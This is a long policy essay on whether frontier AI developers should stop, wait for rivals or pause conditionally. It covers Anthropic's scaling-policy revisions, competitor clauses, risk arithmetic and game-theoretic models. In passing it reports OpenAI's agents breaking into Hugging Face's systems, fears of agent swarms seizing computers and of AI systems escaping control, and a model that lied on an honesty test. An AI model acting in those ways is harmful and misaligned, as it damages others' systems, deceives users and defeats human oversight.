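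The resignation only partly explains the rise in attention. Mowshowitz traces it partly to July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, whom NDTV describes as Anthropic's safety chief, left earlier in 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril". None of those departures drew comparable attention, so personal sacrifice alone is not enough to attract it.

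A whole company's stop would cost far more and should be harder to dismiss, particularly if the company were in the lead. People would suspect a company in fifth place of citing safety to hide a commercial failure. A company can also give this warning only once, and fewer officials may listen to it afterwards. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a mostly critical piece, lists the policy influence that comes with commercial success as one of the points in favour of Anthropic's present course.

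### If every group that trusts itself races

Buterin considers what happens when everyone reasons as a cautious developer does. He starts from the Golden Rule, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He borrows a distinction between asymmetric and symmetric weapons from an essay Alexander wrote in the 2010s. Logical debate is asymmetric because it works better for people who are right, while violence is symmetric because it works just as well for the bad side.

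Racing to build powerful AI is a symmetric strategy because any group that sincerely trusts itself can justify it. Alexander's fallback, if no general pause happens, is for the more safety-minded companies to race ahead to gain time for safety work. Buterin considers this much the same as a US entrepreneur's openly nationalistic call to accelerate, since both plans rest on the reasoning that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good ones, and so we must get there first. He suspects that in most human conflicts both sides have good grounds for thinking they are right.

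If five developers each carry a 0.2 percent risk and each believes it is the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. If each speeds up to get ahead and its risk rises to 0.3 percent as a result, the total goes from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. Since all five have sped up equally, none has gained a lead it could use to work on safety.

The wording of the rule matters a lot, though. "Race if you believe you are the most careful" fails Buterin's test badly, but "Race if independent assessors find that you are much more careful than anyone else" does better, because at most one company could qualify and it could not judge its own carefulness.

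Even if every developer obeyed the rule of stopping, the danger might not end, because the rule applies only to developers that believe their work might kill everyone. A company that dismisses the danger can obey the rule and keep training. If three of five developers are worried and stop, the two least worried remain. The rule even gives a company a reason not to look for dangers, since it has no duty to stop until it finds one. Defenders can fix part of this by tying the duty to the evidence a developer has or ought to have gathered. A reckless company would then be violating its duty, though it would still be training.

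Buterin claims only medium confidence in any of this.

### What Mowshowitz grants

Mowshowitz presumes that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should stop, ideally while telling others to stop too, unless they have a very good reason not to. He says he is not a deontologist, someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results. But he considers racing to superintelligence evil by a deontologist's standards, and thinks anyone who decides to do it anyway should admit that it is.

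Mowshowitz agrees with much of Alexander's argument about strategy. Alexander worries that steps which make a global pause more likely can leave humanity worse off if the pause never comes. A pause needs public alarm, informed politicians and technology for checking compliance. Without a pause, much depends on whether the leading companies care about alignment, and a careful company that has stopped is no longer in the lead. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause, though the best option, probably won't happen, and much of humanity's chance of success therefore lies in cases without one. He also accepts that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, and that extreme forms of SURA could do harm if there is no pause.

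He disagrees about particular actions. He thinks many of them help in both cases, and he expects reasonable forms of stopping to do some good even if no pause follows, although he is unsure. What is right for the world in total may not be right for each group. If almost everyone who worries about AI is already working inside the companies, one more person may do more good outside.

One developer's stop could make a global pause more likely but survival without a pause less likely, and invented figures show how these effects compare. Suppose the chance of a global pause is 10 percent, and humanity's chance of survival is 95 percent with a pause and 75 percent without one. The overall chance of survival is then 77 percent. If the stop raises the chance of a pause to 15 percent but leaves a less careful company in the lead, it improves the overall odds only if the chance of survival without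 a pause falls by less than about 1.2 percentage points. If that chance started at 40 percent instead of 75, it could fall by about 3.2 points before the stop did net harm. So people who expect safety work to fail in a race have more reason to favour stopping, and Alexander names pessimism about alignment as one of the beliefs that would make SURA sensible.

### How small a risk is small enough

Taken literally, a duty never to impose any risk of death without consent would forbid driving to work. Defenders of stopping need a threshold below which imposing a risk is allowed, or at least a sliding scale on which larger risks require stronger reasons.

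A reasonable threshold for extinction risk would be extremely low. The nuclear benchmark is one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, and a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone would mean 830,000 expected deaths a year. Reducing expected deaths to 1,000 a year would require a risk of about one in 8 million a year. Hubinger's estimate, divided among five developers, gives each a risk more than 17,000 times higher than that. A developer whose own staff estimate the risk in whole percentages is so far above a reasonable threshold that the exact threshold makes no practical difference yet.

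In 2006, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out a logical problem with thresholds. Two acts can each carry a risk below the threshold but together exceed it, so the rule permits each act but forbids doing both. With a threshold of 0.1 percent, a developer could approve one training run with a 0.06 percent risk and then another with the same risk. Several developers who each stay below the threshold can also exceed it together.

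The natural fix, applying the threshold to everything all developers do in a year, creates a shared safety budget with a very low limit. What one developer may do then depends on what its rivals have already done. An unconditional duty to stop is therefore clearest when a single company's risk is intolerable by itself.

### Staff in safety roles

Under Alexander's definition of SURA, safety researchers should quit along with everyone else. The argument from consent does not obviously apply to them, because their job is to reduce the risk. It applies more clearly to Coxon and O'Callahan, since one trained models and the other worked on faster chips.

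Safety work can make a company more dangerous. Suppose a developer imposes an annual risk of 0.5 percent, and its safety team could reduce that to 0.4 percent. If the team's results also lead the company to release a stronger model early, and the early release adds 0.15 percentage points, the risk rises to 0.55 percent. A researcher inside the company will rarely know how much risk the early release adds.

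Safety teams also help with recruitment. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses Anthropic of attracting worried people with its public language, as OpenAI once did with its nonprofit structure. Coxon's career fits the accusation, because he joined Anthropic mainly for its reputation for safety and worked there on pretraining.

If everyone who worries about extinction leaves, however, the people deciding whether to release the next model will, on average, care less about that risk. People can also leave one company without leaving the industry, as Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and continued his alignment research.

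Safety staff probably have a weaker duty than Alexander's definition implies. They should leave if their work mainly makes a dangerous project look acceptable, and while they stay they should be willing to say publicly what they think of it. *What just happened?* criticises people in the field who accepted arguments that the good consequences of advanced AI justified building it, and who almost never objected when others misused those arguments. An employee who is not allowed to speak openly about the danger has lost one of the better reasons for staying.

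### When stopping raises the total risk

The view is hardest to defend when displacement is above 1, because a careful developer's decision to stop then increases the danger to everyone.

A strict deontologist would still tell the developer to stop, since the rivals would be responsible for the extra danger. Williams was less strict. In his other example, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but denied that this was as obvious as a utilitarian would claim.

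The developer's case for continuing is in one way better than Jim's case for shooting. The captive whom Jim shoots might otherwise have had some hope of escape, but if the developer is right about its rivals, continuing lowers every person's chance of dying, so everyone would have good reason to consent. It is hard to defend stopping by appealing to the rights of the people at risk if stopping is more dangerous for all of them.

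The developer would have to be right that its rivals would do worse, though, and it has a large financial interest in believing so. It could publish its estimate, let outsiders examine it, and ask a government for permission to continue. If the estimate held up under that examination, continuing would fall under the exception for exposing people to a risk to protect them from a greater one. Until a developer has done this, it should be presumed that it ought to stop, because the people it endangers have only its word that continuing makes them safer.

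## The case for staying at the frontier unless rivals hold back too

The argument for staying at the frontier is that if only the careful companies stop, the careless ones will decide how fast AI advances and how much testing a model gets before release. A developer can make this argument without claiming that its own work is harmless. On this view, it should hold back only when its rivals do too. Until then, it should stay at the frontier, build as carefully as it can, and press for rules that bind everyone.

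The argument is that a company that stops will lose customers to stronger models, then money and researchers, and before long most of its influence over the industry. This matters to the public because a careful company at the frontier can study the most capable models for dangers, and its rivals may copy its practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes one way this copying happens. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". His account deserves some caution because he is describing his own company's influence.

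A careful company also removes little risk by leaving. In the earlier example of four developers at 0.5 percent and a fifth at 0.2, the total falls only from 2.18 to 1.99 percent if the fifth stops and nobody reacts. But if the other four relax because they no longer have a careful competitor to match, and each one's risk rises by a tenth, to 0.55 percent, the total returns to 2.18 percent. If the fifth developer had been as risky as the rest, the others would have had to raise their risk by about a quarter to cancel its departure. So the argument is strongest for a company that is much more careful than its rivals, and weak for one with average safeguards.

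If all five cut to 0.2 percent together, the total would be 1 percent and nobody would fall behind. That is why people who hold this view want joint restraint.

The argument supports staying near the frontier, which doesn't require leading it. Amodei admits that the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. If so, a careful developer could drop to second place, speed up the field less, and keep some of its influence.

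### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has moved its own rules towards this view in stages. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to put stated safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of capability. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls rules of this kind if-then commitments.

Even the 2023 policy had a very narrow exception concerning rivals. According to GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments.

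In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It might now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The justification was that Anthropic would then add only a small risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

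Version 3.0, from February 2026, went much further. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the older versions, Anthropic would pause unless a rival behaved dangerously, but now a close race is reason enough to carry on, even if the rival is no more reckless than Anthropic.

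Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, telling *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave a less familiar reason. He said the old framework put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not believe the company had made unreasonable calls.

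Karnofsky's reason is that a strict pledge can distort the test it depends on, because staff have a motive to find the result inconclusive when the test could cost their company billions of dollars. This is at least as good a reason to have outsiders run the test as to drop the pledge. The pressure also depends on what a positive result would require. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards even though it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for them. But caution in that case required extra safeguards rather than a halt.

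Gallagher cites two critics who predicted this, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht. They argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and compute providers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Karnofsky had also expected revisions, but as a way to improve the policies. In 2024 he compared if-then commitments to a minimum viable product, an early version that a company releases to find its faults. He suggested that critics look less at the lack of rigour and more at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. That test is reasonable for a young field, but a company could pass it by frequently weakening its rules.

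Rivals' conduct gives Anthropic some support for this argument. In August 2025 xAI set a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time and said the rule did not apply to coding models. A developer that paused for months to meet its own threshold would have been competing with a company that stuck to its threshold for only a week.

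### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI took a different route, with a rule about safeguards rather than pausing. In April 2025, it added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework, covering the case where another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two levels of serious danger, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm such a release, it may lower its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

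GovAI found in an October 2025 study that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks assessed risk, explicitly or implicitly, relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Their wording varies a lot. Meta applies its "critical" threshold only if the harm would not occur without "this particular model", and GovAI could not tell how Meta applies this in practice. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed the line in September but kept a statement that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

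GovAI's comparison with aviation is hard to rebut. No airline could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. A defender of the clauses could say, sometimes correctly, that AI misuse is different because a terrorist who can get help from one model gains nothing from a second.

Suppose five AI models are equally popular with would-be attackers. Four of them block 95 percent of attempts at misuse and the fifth blocks only 60 percent, so 12 percent of all attempts succeed. Now the four careful developers weaken their safeguards until their models block 61 percent, still more than the fifth. If attackers stay with the models they already use, the success rate rises from 12 percent to about 39 percent. If every attacker instead knows which model is weakest and switches to it, 40 percent of attempts succeed both before and after the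 change, so the careful developers' stronger safeguards made no difference.

GovAI doubts that attackers always know about the weakest model and can easily switch to it. It also thinks two risky models probably have complementary strengths, so an attacker could do more with both than with either alone. OpenAI's own conditions would forbid the change in the first version of the example, because the risk would rise meaningfully. But OpenAI would be the judge, and it would have to assess a competitor's model and safeguards from outside. GovAI notes that companies struggle to assess even their own.

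The defence is much weaker for accidents. Bad medical advice harms more people if more of the models they use give it. The defence is weaker still for loss of control, because the risks of separate systems add up. An AI system that might escape from OpenAI's computers is just as dangerous if another might escape from xAI's.

In some places, carelessness by others is already no excuse in law. GovAI gives the example of a worker who works in turn at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. He would have fallen ill even if one of the mines had protected him, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. A developer that recognised a danger, installed safeguards and later weakened them to match a rival might be in an even worse position, because it could not claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

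The OpenAI clause and Anthropic's 2024 clause have another fault that should concern supporters of joint restraint. Each lets the company lower its safety standards to match a careless rival's, but neither obliges it to raise them to match a careful rival's. Someone who sincerely wanted everyone to hold back together would include both provisions.

### How small additions become a large total

Even if every company assessed its rivals perfectly, comparing each new model with those already on the market could let the total risk climb without limit. Suppose, for illustration, that frontier AI poses a total risk of 1 percent a year, and that developers accept a new model if it raises the existing total by no more than a tenth. The first new model could raise the total to 1.10 percent, the next could raise it from there to 1.21 percent, and so on.

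| Releases so far | Total yearly risk | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | |
| 1 | 1.10% | 0.10 points |
| 5 | 1.61% | 0.15 points |
| 10 | 2.59% | 0.24 points |
| 20 | 6.73% | 0.61 points |

If five developers each release two models a year, they reach the last row in two years. The twentieth model adds six times as much risk as the first, but its developer can still truthfully say that it raises the existing risk by a tenth.

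GovAI calls this the "boiling frog" dynamic and distinguishes it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company's defection leads the others to drop their safeguards at once. A sudden drop would at least attract attention, but in the gradual version each decision looks justified on its own and no regulator tracks their combined effect.

The obvious repair is to keep the baseline at the original 1 percent. If developers had to compare every model with that figure, the total could never exceed 1.10 percent, but they would have to agree on how to divide the extra 0.10 percentage points, which would effectively give them a shared safety budget. The ratchet is therefore a strong argument both for joint limits and against letting each company match its rivals until those limits are in place.

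### Employees ask for the means to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short open letter reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The case for joint restraint rests on the letter's central claim that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories warn that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development.

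The signatories are not asking anyone to slow down yet, which made the letter easier to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they signed for quite different reasons. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a planned approach to panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive.

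Amodei signed the letter, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, who holds the same post at Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it. Mowshowitz quotes a count from 28 July of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, about 4 percent of the three companies' combined staff. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn and presumably include many people who don't work on research. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

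The letter is good evidence that people in charge of frontier research feel unable to slow down alone. It does not show that they are right, since executives have an obvious interest in believing that only governments can make them stop. If the argument about careless rivals is sound, xAI's absence seriously weakens tools for joint pacing.

### What Amodei asks of others and what Anthropic does alone

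In two essays, Amodei made the case more fully than any other head of a frontier developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he gave two reasons for slowing down now: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

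He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year were too weak to deceive or to carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn plenty from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that a coordinated slowdown would provide this time without the companies losing their commercial position or the United States losing its lead.

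Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether it was keeping its promises. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, because laws take time, Amodei also wanted companies to start setting standards together voluntarily.

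Of the steps a developer could take alone, admitting evaluators required the least sacrifice, because the developer could still train at full speed. Rivals would also rely on evaluators to trust each other's restraint later. Mowshowitz, writing about the November essay, thinks the companies have not given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

In November Amodei called for legislation based on five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises. It would apply only to frontier companies. Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as at launch. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded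 evaluators. No one could use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators would also stop developers from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no values for the thresholds.

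He also wants the law to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public. Here the earlier claim about careless rivals supports regulation directly. If the law binds every company, a careful one is no longer at a competitive disadvantage and can't use that as an excuse for not holding back.

In the meantime, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

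Anthropic asks for a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, but it waits 14 days on its own. Comparing the two periods gives a rough idea of how long Anthropic thinks it can wait if its rivals don't.

Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay is less impressive given Anthropic's own speed. Weeks earlier, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, even if the company stopped all work for six weeks, it would make as much progress in a year as it previously made in about 21 months. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares,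 listed on 19 November, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading has many possible causes, but this rise does not support the fear that markets punish any sign of restraint.

### The promise to stop

Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that AI has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

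This promise fits his case for joint restraint even though it does not depend on what rivals do. A careful company can justify staying at the frontier only if its care reduces the danger. If nobody could build AI safely, a careful developer would add to the risk without improving the outcome, and it would have no reason to stay.

The promise is weak in practice because nobody knows what would trigger it. Under the old scaling policy, Anthropic named capabilities and safeguards in advance, so an outsider could at least ask whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new promise depends on what the company comes to believe. Karnofsky's worry about pressure applies even more here, since stopping for good would cost a newly listed company far more than a pause. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out that it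 could not.

A promise to stop if safety proves impossible also doesn't cover a large risk that care might reduce. A developer could impose a risk of 0.5 percent a year, more than its share of any plausible budget, and still sincerely believe that safe AI is eventually possible.

Only the first of Amodei's three grounds concerns rivals. The other two, that AI could bring large benefits and that safe AI is possible, would hold even if every developer in the world agreed to stop tomorrow. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If not, he opposes a joint stop even though he supports a joint slowdown, and he should not give his rivals' behaviour as the main reason for declining to stop. Some members of Congress already want more than pacing: Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's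 Not Enough* reports that Representative Greg Casar answered the essay by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

### Plan C

Scott Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. In *Open Thread 427* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he complains that debates about pausing mostly get stuck on the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral.

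If the world does not agree to pause, he would fall back on "Plan C". *Contra Scott on SURA* gives Vitalik Buterin's hostile but clear summary of it. As Buterin describes it, companies that take alignment seriously race for now to get as far as possible ahead of those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause among themselves, put all their effort into making one AI system safe, and release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker supports this side of the debate in "Three Points on AI Safety".

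An agreement among careful developers lengthens the lead they can use. Suppose A and B are careful developers and C is a careless one, and A is three months ahead of B and eight months ahead of C. If A pauses alone, B passes it after three months. If A and B agree not to go beyond A's present level, they have eight months before C reaches it. But they can lose most of that time if either breaks the agreement.

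Alexander puts the chance that a really good version of the plan would work at over 90 percent. He explained to Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that he puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and thought a well-executed plan would reduce it to a little less than half of that. He based this on how much better than average he judged the plan would be, not on any estimate of how long alignment takes. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect a solution within a lead of 6 to 12 months.

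In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz describes how developers might succeed by using a series of ordinary safety techniques that work just long enough for AI systems to take over the alignment research. He considers this possible but sees several ways it could fail. The techniques may not be good enough, the companies may apply them badly, and even an AI that does what its developers want could lead to disaster, because the developers have no good plan for what to do with it.

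A more immediate difficulty is that the lead may be too small. If US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, a careful one cannot expect to be 6 to 12 months ahead of a careless American rival. It might have that lead over Chinese developers, but only if nearly all the leading American companies join the pause. Plan C is the fallback for when cooperation is lacking, yet it would then need most of that cooperation to work.

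Amodei denies that Anthropic is racing in this sense. In his November essay he writes that the Race to the Top is not a sprint to finish a safe system before a careless rival finishes a dangerous one. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two strategies apart, since a company following either one trains near the frontier, publishes safety research and says it will slow down when the time comes.

### Every company can say this of itself

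Buterin objects to racing because any group that trusts itself can justify it. The same objection applies to waiting for rivals. Suppose all five frontier developers sincerely want to slow down together, but each refuses to go first. They all train at full speed, just as they would if none of them cared. Each can cite a competitor as the reason it can't slow down, and if the American companies agreed among themselves, they could all cite China.

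Defenders can reply, with good reason, that companies can all hold back if each follows the rule "hold back as soon as the others do" and can check what the others are doing. The race gets faster if every company instead follows the rule "race, because we are the careful ones". No company has to believe it is better than the rest to follow the defenders' rule, but the rule fails when one important developer rejects it or when nobody believes the others' promises.

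A company whose only objection to stopping is that its rivals would continue can show that it means this by promising to stop if they all do. The promise doesn't restrict the company until every rival has agreed. In March 2026 campaigners asked AI companies to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already informally agreed in principle to something like this. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new scaling policy stopped short of an explicit commitment. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thought the request was reasonable but so unlikely to lead to a pause that it would mainly raise awareness.

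Anthropic does better on support for legislation. Amodei has asked for laws that would let a regulator block his own company's models and let individual states set stricter rules. A company that only wanted an excuse to stay at the frontier would be unlikely to ask for this, although it might if it expected Congress to refuse.

Embedded evaluators could also help settle which company, if any, is much more careful than the rest, so nobody would have to rely on a company's own claims.

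China is the hardest case for the condition that rivals hold back too. Amodei's own figures suggest that American developers could jointly slow down by some months without falling behind, and Mowshowitz reads him as accepting that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. A developer that waits for every company in the world to hold back is setting a condition that may never be met. Others can tell whether they have met its terms if it names the rivals that matter, the restraint it wants from them and the evidence it would accept. Without such terms, the developer can go on adding to the total risk for as long as any company is still training models.

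## The case for conditional restraint

A developer that has named its conditions must still decide whether to stop first. It can keep training until its rivals commit to stopping, or it can stop for a limited time and resume if they do not follow.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has come close to making the first offer. In January 2026 an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. In the clip, which Shapira replays in *Special Report*, Hassabis answers "I think so" and adds that the coordination would be hard.

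Conditional offers to stop can leave every company waiting for the others. They work better if the condition is a signature: "I will stop on 1 March if you have signed this same promise by then." Once both have signed, both have to stop on the same day. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies a similar idea to employees. It proposes surveying them to find out which conditional pledge, if any, they would sign in public, as a step towards a coordinated work stoppage.

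### When going first works

Whether a first move succeeds depends on what the rivals want. Suppose two developers, A and B, choose each month whether to hold back or race. In the invented monthly payoffs below, the first number is A's and the second is B's, and higher is better. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would rather hold back together than race together.

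| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a 2019 description of the race on safety in almost these terms.

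Now suppose each company believes it would probably lose control of what it built if it raced ahead alone. The payoff for racing against a rival that holds back then falls from 4 to 2, and that change alone produces an assurance game.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Two companies that both want restraint can end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

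In the assurance game, A can get B to stop by stopping first. Once A has visibly stopped, B gets 3 by stopping and 2 by racing, so it stops too. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would get 3 by stopping and 4 by racing, so it would race and leave A with nothing. A then needs a matching pledge, which commits it to hold back for exactly as long as B does. If B believes the pledge, it expects that if it races, A will soon race too, so in the long run B gets 3 by stopping and 1 by racing.

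The pledge deters B only if A can catch it quickly. If B secretly starts racing, it gets 4 a month until A notices and resumes, then 1 a month, instead of the 3 a month it would get by continuing to hold back. B gains only if it stays undetected for more than two thirds of the time left in the contest. With 12 months left, A has eight months to catch B, but with three months left it has only two. Matching is therefore weakest near the end, when the models are likely to be most dangerous. A company that expects its rival to cheat near the end also has a reason to cheat a little earlier.

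It is hard to tell which game the real companies are playing. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that even if every company agreed that a slowdown would make AI safer, none would want to slow down first, but that is true in both tables. Hassabis's answer doesn't settle it either, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a joint pause to a joint race. A better test would be whether Google DeepMind would keep to the pause if it could go on training unnoticed.

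### A pause with a way back

Irving made the main proposal for one developer to stop before the others in November 2026, in his reply to Scott Alexander's attack on unilateral stopping. Under this proposal, one frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would announce that it has stopped capability research. It might stop only its frontier training runs, or also the small-scale research that makes later models stronger.

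The company defines the pause itself, to suit its existing teams and projects. Irving considers this much easier than finding a definition that every company accepts, and it disrupts the company's other work less. The company says it wants to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time, so that it fits better with what they do. Meanwhile, it moves its capability researchers to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

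The usual objection to a lone pause is that a less cautious company would take the lead. *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that this ignores many of the effects a pause might have. In the tables, the objection amounts to assuming that B will race whatever A does.

A limited trial also needs much less trust than a permanent stop. Suppose the contest lasts 12 months and A stops for the first two while B races. A loses 2 over those two months compared with racing from the start. If B then joins, A gets 3 instead of 1 for each of the remaining ten months, a gain of 20. The trial is worthwhile for A if B is more than 10 percent likely to join. If A also permanently lost some customers in a failed trial, and got only 0.5 a month after resuming, B would have to be more than 28 percent likely to join. These figures count only A's own interests, so a company that also cared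 about the public's safety should accept a lower chance of B joining.

Irving argues that a conditional promise is not necessarily easier to get from a company than an outright pause, even though a company willing to pause whatever happens might be expected to pause if its rivals do. A company that makes a conditional promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, some of which depends on reasoning about how they will respond to each other. He thinks companies tend not to act on that kind of evidence. They can much more easily carry out an instruction to stop all large training runs on Monday.

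He is probably right about how companies behave, but his own plan has the same difficulty, because the company has to judge its rivals when it decides whether to resume, even though it can start its pause without judging anybody.

### A pause to win a treaty

The AI Futures Project wants something similar on a national scale. Its response to Amodei's November essay, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Even then, the United States would go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China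 down.

Lifland thinks a treaty will probably be necessary because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the US lead over China is much shorter than that. If so, a pause by one company would achieve little on its own, but it might still help start treaty talks.

Chinese suspicion makes it harder for restraint to work as a signal. When American executives called for slower development in September, Chinese state media dismissed it as a response to Chinese competition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. An actual pause would be more convincing because the United States would have to give something up. It would also need a willing government, and WKAR reports that President Trump has said only China is happy about a slowdown. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has argued for a negotiated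 freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that people keep control of AI.

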